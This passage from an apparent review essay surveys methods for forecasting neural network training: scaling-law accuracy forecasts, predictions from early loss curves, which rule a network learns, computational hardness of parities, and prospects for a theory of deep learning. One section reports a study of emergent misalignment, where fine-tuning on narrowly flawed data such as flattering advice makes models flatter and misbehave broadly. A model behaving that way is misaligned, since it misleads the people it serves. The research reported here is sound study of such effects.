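with A and α fitted separately for each test. Suppose that a model gets half the questions right and that α = 0.2. With ten times as much computing, −log Q falls from 0.69 to 0.44, so the accuracy rises to 65%. Another factor of ten raises it to 76%. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the accuracy so that guessing counts as zero.

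Krajewski and colleagues fitted a formula for accuracy to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to forecast the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The forecasts were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points across twelve tests. The error was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They found that an older approach, which forecasts the loss first and then converts it into accuracy, was less accurate because the errors of the two stages add up.

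The target run used 6.7 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs. But the forecast requires all of the small runs, and seven of the largest size would together use more compute than the target. The method therefore saves the most compute when the target is far larger than the runs used to fit the formula, or when the same small runs support many forecasts. Krajewski and colleagues mention an earlier and more ambitious example, in which OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on coding problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. The average improved smoothly with scale, but performance on individual problems did not always improve.

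Average scores over several tests are also easier to forecast than scores on single tests. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that scores on individual tests vary considerably between successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), especially for small models. Measures based on the probability a model assigns to the correct text vary less than counts of correct answers.

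Small runs may also contain no information about a skill that appears only in large ones. *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that on some tests, models do no better than chance until they are trained with a lot of compute. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above chance because their results were too noisy to fit. If all the small runs fall below that threshold, there are no usable results to fit the formula to.

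### Forecasts from the beginning of a run

A forecaster can watch the start of the full run instead of training smaller models. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs, showed forecasters the first 20% of each, and asked them to predict the rest of the curve. Some of the forecasters were language models, which also received the training settings, a description of the experiment and parts of its code.

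Zhao and colleagues score forecasts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming the last observed value will never change. On the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.66, and the best method that only continues the curve scored 0.62. On the much noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. Every method did much worse on runs that individual users had uploaded to a public website, mostly because these runs had few recorded measurements.

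Such a forecast needs a fifth of the training, so it saves at most 80% of the cost. With only a tenth of the run, the two strongest language models still scored 0.51 to 0.54. Forecasts can also help developers choose which of several runs to continue. In ten sets of pretraining runs, continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would end best saved about two thirds of the total training cost, and the final loss was on average very close to the best in the set. In sets of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs, choosing by forecast was no more useful than continuing whichever run was ahead.

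Knowledge about training is sometimes enough to predict the effect of a change without observing it. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models in pairs and froze some of one model's weights in each pair from step 150 onwards. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change but saw only an earlier part of the run. They correctly predicted which model would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would increase the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

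No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. When a failure was 2% of the training budget away, the language models rated the failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 10% away, this fell to between 61% and 67%. When forecasters were allowed false alarms on at most one in five healthy runs, all but one missed more than half of the failures. The exception monitored the same quantity that Zhao and colleagues had used to label many of the runs as failures.

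### Which function the network learns

An accurate forecast of a network's loss may not predict how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a network might be trained to turn English statements into questions using only simple sentences, such as "The dog can bark", which becomes "Can the dog bark?" Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front fits these data perfectly, and so does moving the main clause's auxiliary verb. But in "The dog that can swim has barked", the first rule would move "can", while the second would correctly move "has".

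*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small language models trained on data of this kind with 80 different random seeds. For several mixtures of training sentences, the models scored either close to 100% or close to 0% when tested on sentences that distinguish between the rules. Most six-layer models scored 100% and a few scored 0%, while all three-layer models scored around 70%. Averaging over seeds would hide this difference, since seven models at 100% and three at 0% also average 70%. There was also no sign in the smaller models' scores that the larger models would split into two groups.

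The split doesn't show up in the loss either. A similar study, *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), reports that training loss and accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences were consistent across seeds. On unfamiliar sentences, some runs settled on one of the rules and others kept switching between them. So neither scaling laws nor forecasts of the loss curve can predict which rule a given run will learn. The method of Ilyas and Engstrom could in principle estimate how removing some sentences would affect a model's answers, but it needs a finished run, and its straight-line forecasts are likely to miss a sudden switch between rules.

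Two projects from 2026 instead try to forecast a model's general behaviour from its fine-tuning data. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) study data that appear harmless but change a model's preferences, such as its favourite animal. They run the data through the model before fine-tuning, average its internal activations, and add this average to the activations while the model answers test questions. This took about a fifth of fine-tuning's computing time for one model and about a tenth for another. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, named the favoured item.

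| Favoured item | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts were close. The third was in the right direction but far too low, and the fourth was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result. A real forecaster would have to choose the strength before knowing the outcome.

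In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) study *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on data with a narrow flaw makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, a data set of flattering business advice is consistent with both a model that flatters people only about business and one that flatters them about everything. For each combination of model, data set and type of misbehaviour, a forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning will make the misbehaviour significantly more common. To check the forecasts, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each type of misbehaviour.

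Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a case where the misbehaviour increased above one where it didn't, was between 0.48 and 0.65, and guessing would give 0.5. Chen and colleagues reached 0.80 by combining four pieces of information:

- how often this type of misbehaviour had increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how strongly the data push towards it, as judged by a language model that reads a sample of the data
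- how strongly the data push towards any type of misbehaviour
- how often the model already misbehaves in this way

A simple statistical model, fitted to the outcomes for 12 weaker language models, turned these into a probability. It was then tested on five stronger models and on data sets not used in the fitting. The forecast requires no fine-tuning of the new model, though the weaker ones had to be fine-tuned first.

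Of these forecasts for language models, this one comes closest to predicting which function a network will learn when its data allow several, but it gives only a probability for a broad tendency. In a test where the misbehaviour increased in half of the cases, it was correct about 70% of the time. Chen and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning with 1,000 examples, and multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open conversation. Using the forecasts to remove harmful examples from real training data usually improved the models' multiple-choice answers, but it was unclear whether the models behaved better in longer conversations.

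## Whether the hardness applies to real training runs

We still can't forecast well which function a network will learn, and universality may be one reason. If training can carry out any efficient computation, perhaps no theory can predict how a network will behave on new inputs with much less computation than training it would take. This is a stronger claim than any Abbe and Sandon make, and it depends on four premises that their theorem doesn't establish.

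1. *The networks in use can emulate any efficient learner.* Batch sizes and number formats leave this open for many runs, but the known constructions need specially designed networks, and some ordinary networks with random starting weights provably fail at efficiently learnable tasks. Fine-tuning is less clear, because it starts from weights that earlier training has already shaped, so limits that rely on random weights don't cover it.
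2. *The data could be anything.* Chatziafratis and colleagues had to choose every example and its position to make an SVM's training hard to predict, and nobody collects photographs or text that way. But data that show the steps of a computation can teach it even to a very simple model.
3. *The forecast has to be exact.* The hardness results concern details such as the sign of one weight, whereas forecasts of average loss and test scores already work fairly well. However, the choice between two grammar rules is also a single bit, and the loss doesn't reveal it.
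4. *Typical runs are as hard to predict as the worst ones.* Neither P-completeness nor PSPACE-hardness implies this. Some families of random circuits, for example, take much less parallel time to evaluate than their depth suggests.

If any of these premises is false, universality doesn't show that a predictive theory is hopeless. Such a theory could still be hopeless for other reasons, and the broadest argument for that conclusion doesn't use the universality theorem.

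### Computational irreducibility

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram (2024) predicts that machine learning will never have a "general science" of the traditional mathematical kind. He bases this on computational irreducibility, his claim that the behaviour of many systems can't be worked out faster than by running them.

Most of his evidence comes from systems much simpler than neural networks. In one, a row of black and white cells changes step by step, and each cell at each step follows one of two fixed rules. These rule choices correspond to a network's weights. Training changes one randomly chosen rule at a time and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps.

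The search easily found such patterns, and different random switches led to different solutions. A person can design a simple solution by using the second rule in one well-chosen place, but the search normally doesn't find it. Most of its solutions look complicated and have no parts with a recognizable purpose. Similar methods also learned to approximate a simple numerical function and to continue a sine wave.

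Wolfram concludes that training finds a computation that happens to do the task rather than building a mechanism for it, much as someone might build a wall from whatever stones are lying around. He expects these computations to be irreducible, so we could trace every step of a trained network without finding a shorter explanation of its behaviour. He thinks restricting training to mechanisms that people understand would sacrifice much of its power.

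The experiments don't prove that the computations have no shortcuts, since a pattern can look complicated and still follow a simple formula. The search also didn't have to find a general method, because its goal was a pattern that dies out after 50 steps, and a rule arrangement only has to achieve that once. Wolfram is mainly concerned with explaining trained networks, which a forecaster may not need to do. A forecast that a network will learn to add correctly is useful even if nobody can explain how it adds.

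Wolfram himself argues that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of simpler behaviour, just as a gas can flow smoothly even though its molecules move in complicated ways. He counts the smooth training curves of large networks as an example, but doubts that we will learn much from such regularities about how a network processes information. His argument is therefore compatible with accurate forecasts of the loss, but leaves much less hope of forecasting which algorithm a network will learn.

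### Programs in the data and learners in the network

In at least one well-studied case, training produced a mechanism that people can recognize. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from a fraction, such as 30%, of the possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorized these pairs but did no better than chance on the rest. Much later, when its training loss was close to the minimum, its accuracy on the remaining pairs jumped to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps.

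Researchers then worked out how the network adds. It places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. On a clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The network does this on several circles at once, with different spacings between the numbers, and outputs the answer that fits all of them.

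This counts against Wolfram's picture, but it doesn't make forecasting look easy. The training data contained only questions and answers, and memorizing them fitted the data as well as the clock method did. A forecaster couldn't have predicted from the data or the loss curve that the network would switch methods, or when.

The post hypothesizes that deep learning generally works by finding compact programs made of reusable parts, but acknowledges that the evidence shows only that networks can do this, not that they always do. *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* sketches a similar idea, in which the network acts roughly like a general-purpose computer with limited running time and each setting of its weights acts like a program.

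If this is right, predicting what a network learns from rich data means predicting which programs it will find. Text written by people contains the results of many computations, such as solved equations or code with its output, and sometimes the steps as well. Ordinary data may therefore already contain very complicated computations, so a pessimist about predicting training doesn't need to assume that the data could be anything.

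Complicated computations in the data don't always make the result of training hard to forecast, though. If the data contain thousands of worked examples of long multiplication, one can reasonably expect a large enough model to learn it, even without knowing any of the model's weights. Forecasting is harder when nobody has noticed a computation in the data, or when several programs fit the data equally well.

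A trained network may also be a learner. Language models can learn a pattern from examples in their input without any change to their weights, an ability called *in-context learning*. *Deep learning as program synthesis* cites research that attributes this ability mainly to *induction heads*, small circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. These circuits form abruptly during training, at the same time as in-context learning improves sharply.

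Once a network can learn from its inputs, its answers depend on data that may not exist until long after training. Predicting those answers exactly would require accounting for everything the network might learn from any future input, so the difficulty that universality creates for predicting training can return when people use the model. Predicting the network's method may still be feasible. For instance, if we knew that a model had learned to carry out Gaussian elimination reliably, we could predict its success on any hidden parity.

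### Which algorithms training can reach

The alignment researcher Dmitry Vaintrob uses parities to argue that gradient training can find only some of the algorithms a network can express. In *The subset parity learning problem*, he compares training to a treasure hunt with a device whose "warmer" or "colder" readings are almost always random. The gradient contains a signal that points towards the hidden subset, but the signal is too weak to detect amid the noise from the random choice of examples.

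Vaintrob says SGD can't learn parities in polynomial time, whatever the polynomial-size architecture, batch size or starting weights. This contradicts Abbe and Sandon's theorem. His proof sketch assumes that training uses only averages over examples and treats the differences between examples as noise, so his conclusion holds for large batches with coarse gradients, but not for SGD in general.

His explanation of why parities are difficult is still useful. He suggests that training can learn an algorithm only by building it from simpler pieces, each of which is easy to find and reduces the loss. Parities have no such pieces, but the staircase functions described earlier do. If this is true of ordinary networks, a forecaster can ignore most programs a network could represent and look for the ones that training can reach in small steps.

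More varied data can create such steps. Vaintrob notes that an advanced language model might solve a parity problem because it was trained on many mathematical texts, even though it couldn't have learned the answer from labelled examples alone. He suspects that models trained this way end up with general methods that work but aren't the most efficient. He is tentative about this because it isn't clear that real training involves problems like parity. If he is right, a forecaster has to consider how training reaches a solution as well as which solution is best for the data.

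### Hard targets without bad local minima

A network's *loss landscape* is its loss plotted as height over all possible weight settings. Training may fail because it gets stuck in a local minimum, a low point that isn't the lowest. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that a target can be hard to learn even when the landscape has no such minima.

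They study *tree tensor networks*, which pass information from the inputs up a tree to a single output. Each node uses a table of trainable numbers to combine the signals from below. The node's output is linear in each signal separately but not in all of them together, just as xy is linear in x and in y but not in the pair. These networks can represent any formula of logic gates that uses each input once, including parities. They are quick to evaluate, but full gradient descent with limited precision can't use them to learn an unknown parity in polynomial time.

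Furman and colleagues prove that if such a network can represent the target exactly and its weights are as small as possible for the function they compute, every local minimum is also a global minimum. If the starting weights meet this size condition, training with infinitely small steps preserves it. Without the condition, bad local minima can exist, but there is always a path from them to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. They checked their main proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

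They suggest that parities are hard because of *saddle points*, where the loss surface is level but eventually falls in some direction. For example, a network can compute the parity of four bits with two lower nodes that each read two bits and a top node that combines their outputs. If every number in every node's table is 1/2, the network gives "odd" and "even" the same score for every input. The loss can fall only if all three nodes change, because a node whose numbers are all 1/2 responds the same way to whatever it reads, which removes any information about the parity. Close to this saddle point, the loss can therefore fall by no more than a constant times the cube of the distance moved.

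For 64 bits, at least 33 nodes have to change together: the 32 lowest and the one at the top. The limit on the improvement shrinks with the 33rd power of the distance moved, so moving half as far makes that limit about 8.6 billion times smaller. The path down therefore starts out almost perfectly flat.

In an appendix, Furman and colleagues discuss what this implies for SGD. They treat each step as a step of full gradient descent plus random noise. Escaping from a hollow by chance then takes a time that grows exponentially with its depth relative to the noise, so it helps a great deal if there are no bad hollows. But a very flat saddle can still slow training down. Suppose that the loss falls like −sᵏ at a distance s from the saddle. Without noise, s grows at the rate

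$$\frac{ds}{dt} = k\,s^{k-1}.$$

Going from s = 0.01 to s = 1 takes 2.3 units of time if k = 2, 1,250 if k = 4 and about 10¹⁴ if k = 10.

Noise could shorten these times, and Furman and colleagues say that a flat saddle may not be enough to make learning hard. They also assume that the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point, which they call unrealistic. More importantly for universality, they model the differences between examples as purely random noise, which is reasonable for large batches if the gradients don't vary too much. But Abbe and Sandon's network learns parities by storing exactly those differences, so we can't infer from the appendix how hard a target is for SGD on single examples.

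The paper makes it less plausible that worst-case hardness is typical, because it shows that the same kind of network can have an equally benign loss landscape for easy and hard targets. A target's hardness may come from a specific property that a theory could try to measure, such as how many parts of the network have to change at once. But the link to the hardness theorem is only a conjecture, because the theorem concerns the parity of an unknown subset of the bits, while the saddle calculation uses the parity of all of them.

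The result also doesn't cover generalization. The loss in these theorems is computed over every possible input, so a network with zero loss is correct on all of them. Real training data leave out many inputs, and several functions may fit the data equally well.

### A theory of averages

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) predict in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers will develop a mathematical theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics". They want it to resemble the parts of physics that predict how a gas behaves without following every molecule. The theory would mostly describe aggregates, and its goal would be accurate average-case predictions rather than worst-case guarantees.

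Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail for many networks that are small, handcrafted or otherwise unusual, and they accept this to keep the theory simple. Abbe and Sandon's network is an extreme example of handcrafting, so its unpredictability wouldn't count against the theory. Simon and colleagues answer five common objections to a theory of deep learning, but computational hardness isn't one of them.

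They argue that natural data must have a lot in common, because very similar learning methods work on images, sound and text, yet no method can generalize on arbitrary data. Researchers have already found some shared patterns. In many languages, word frequencies follow Zipf's law, which in its simplest form means that the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Images and sounds follow power laws too, and have structure at many scales.

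Trained networks can also be surprisingly similar. Diffusion models generate images by gradually turning random noise into a picture. Simon and colleagues describe diffusion models with quite different architectures that produced nearly identical images from the same starting noise. This agreement is much more detailed than a similar average loss, and it suggests that the data largely determined what the models learned. But the language models that learned different grammar rules had the same architecture and differed only in their random seeds. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how widely networks converge, and that the answer partly depends on how researchers measure similarity.

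The programme's clearest practical success is a method for choosing the learning rate, called *maximal update parameterization*, or μP. In the usual set-up, the best learning rate changes with the width of the network. μP adjusts the starting weights and learning rates so that the best setting stays nearly the same. Developers can therefore find a good learning rate on a narrow network and use it for a much wider one, without trial runs at full size. The underlying theory describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

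Other aggregates still lack a theory. For example, no theory can reliably predict scaling-law exponents for realistic models. Simon and colleagues also expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They compare it to physics, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They look to *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to identify the mechanisms inside trained networks, to connect the two.

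### What alignment researchers need to predict

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, are especially interested in this "psychology". In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares the present situation to the early days of steam engines, when preventing disasters required a scientific understanding of how the engines worked. He hopes that a theory relating training data to a model's internal structure will eventually help developers choose data that produce the behaviour they want.

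Forecasts of averages wouldn't be enough for that. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) points out that a learner may favour a simple solution over a more accurate, complicated one, so data intended to teach a complex system of human values could produce a simplistic and dangerous substitute. This is an argument that alignment needs a theory of how data shape a network, but it leaves open whether one is possible.

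Both works draw on *singular learning theory*, a theory of idealized Bayesian learners. Such a learner considers every setting of the weights and gives more probability to those that fit the data better, whereas SGD follows a single path. This difference can matter a lot for parities, where an ideal Bayesian learner would identify the hidden subset from slightly more than n examples, but training on averages would fail. In the comments on a post by the blogger LawrenceC, a supporter of the theory agrees that SGD isn't Bayesian learning, but expects Bayesian probabilities to explain much of what SGD does. Another commenter considers the two meaningfully different. Experiments could help settle this by checking whether the functions networks learn are usually those with high Bayesian probability.

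LawrenceC has changed his mind about how much theory can achieve. In *Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues, he reports widespread pessimism about deep learning theory among AI developers and academics. He later gives the field more credit in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, because he has learned that μP grew out of years of cumulative work. He still thinks a theory of why networks generalize and which features they learn is "far from established". His doubts come from what the field has achieved so far, not from any proof that prediction is computationally hard. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* thinks theorists have focused on the wrong things and should pay more attention to the data.

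Wolfram agrees with Simon and colleagues that large networks show simple regularities, such as smooth training curves, but they disagree about whether similar regularities will explain what networks compute. The clock method for addition is evidence that they will, while Wolfram's rule arrays are evidence that they won't, but both examples are tiny compared with a modern language model. Predictability also depends on how often the data determine which function a network learns. If they usually do, as with the diffusion models, a theory of data could predict a great deal. If the outcome often depends on the random seed, as with the grammar rules, even a good theory could give only probabilities unless it also took the seed into account.

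Such a theory might also come too late to be useful for safety. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within a decade, but they think that building up to a theory of large language models will take a long time. They hope that partial theories will be useful sooner, and that human scientists working with AI will speed up the research.
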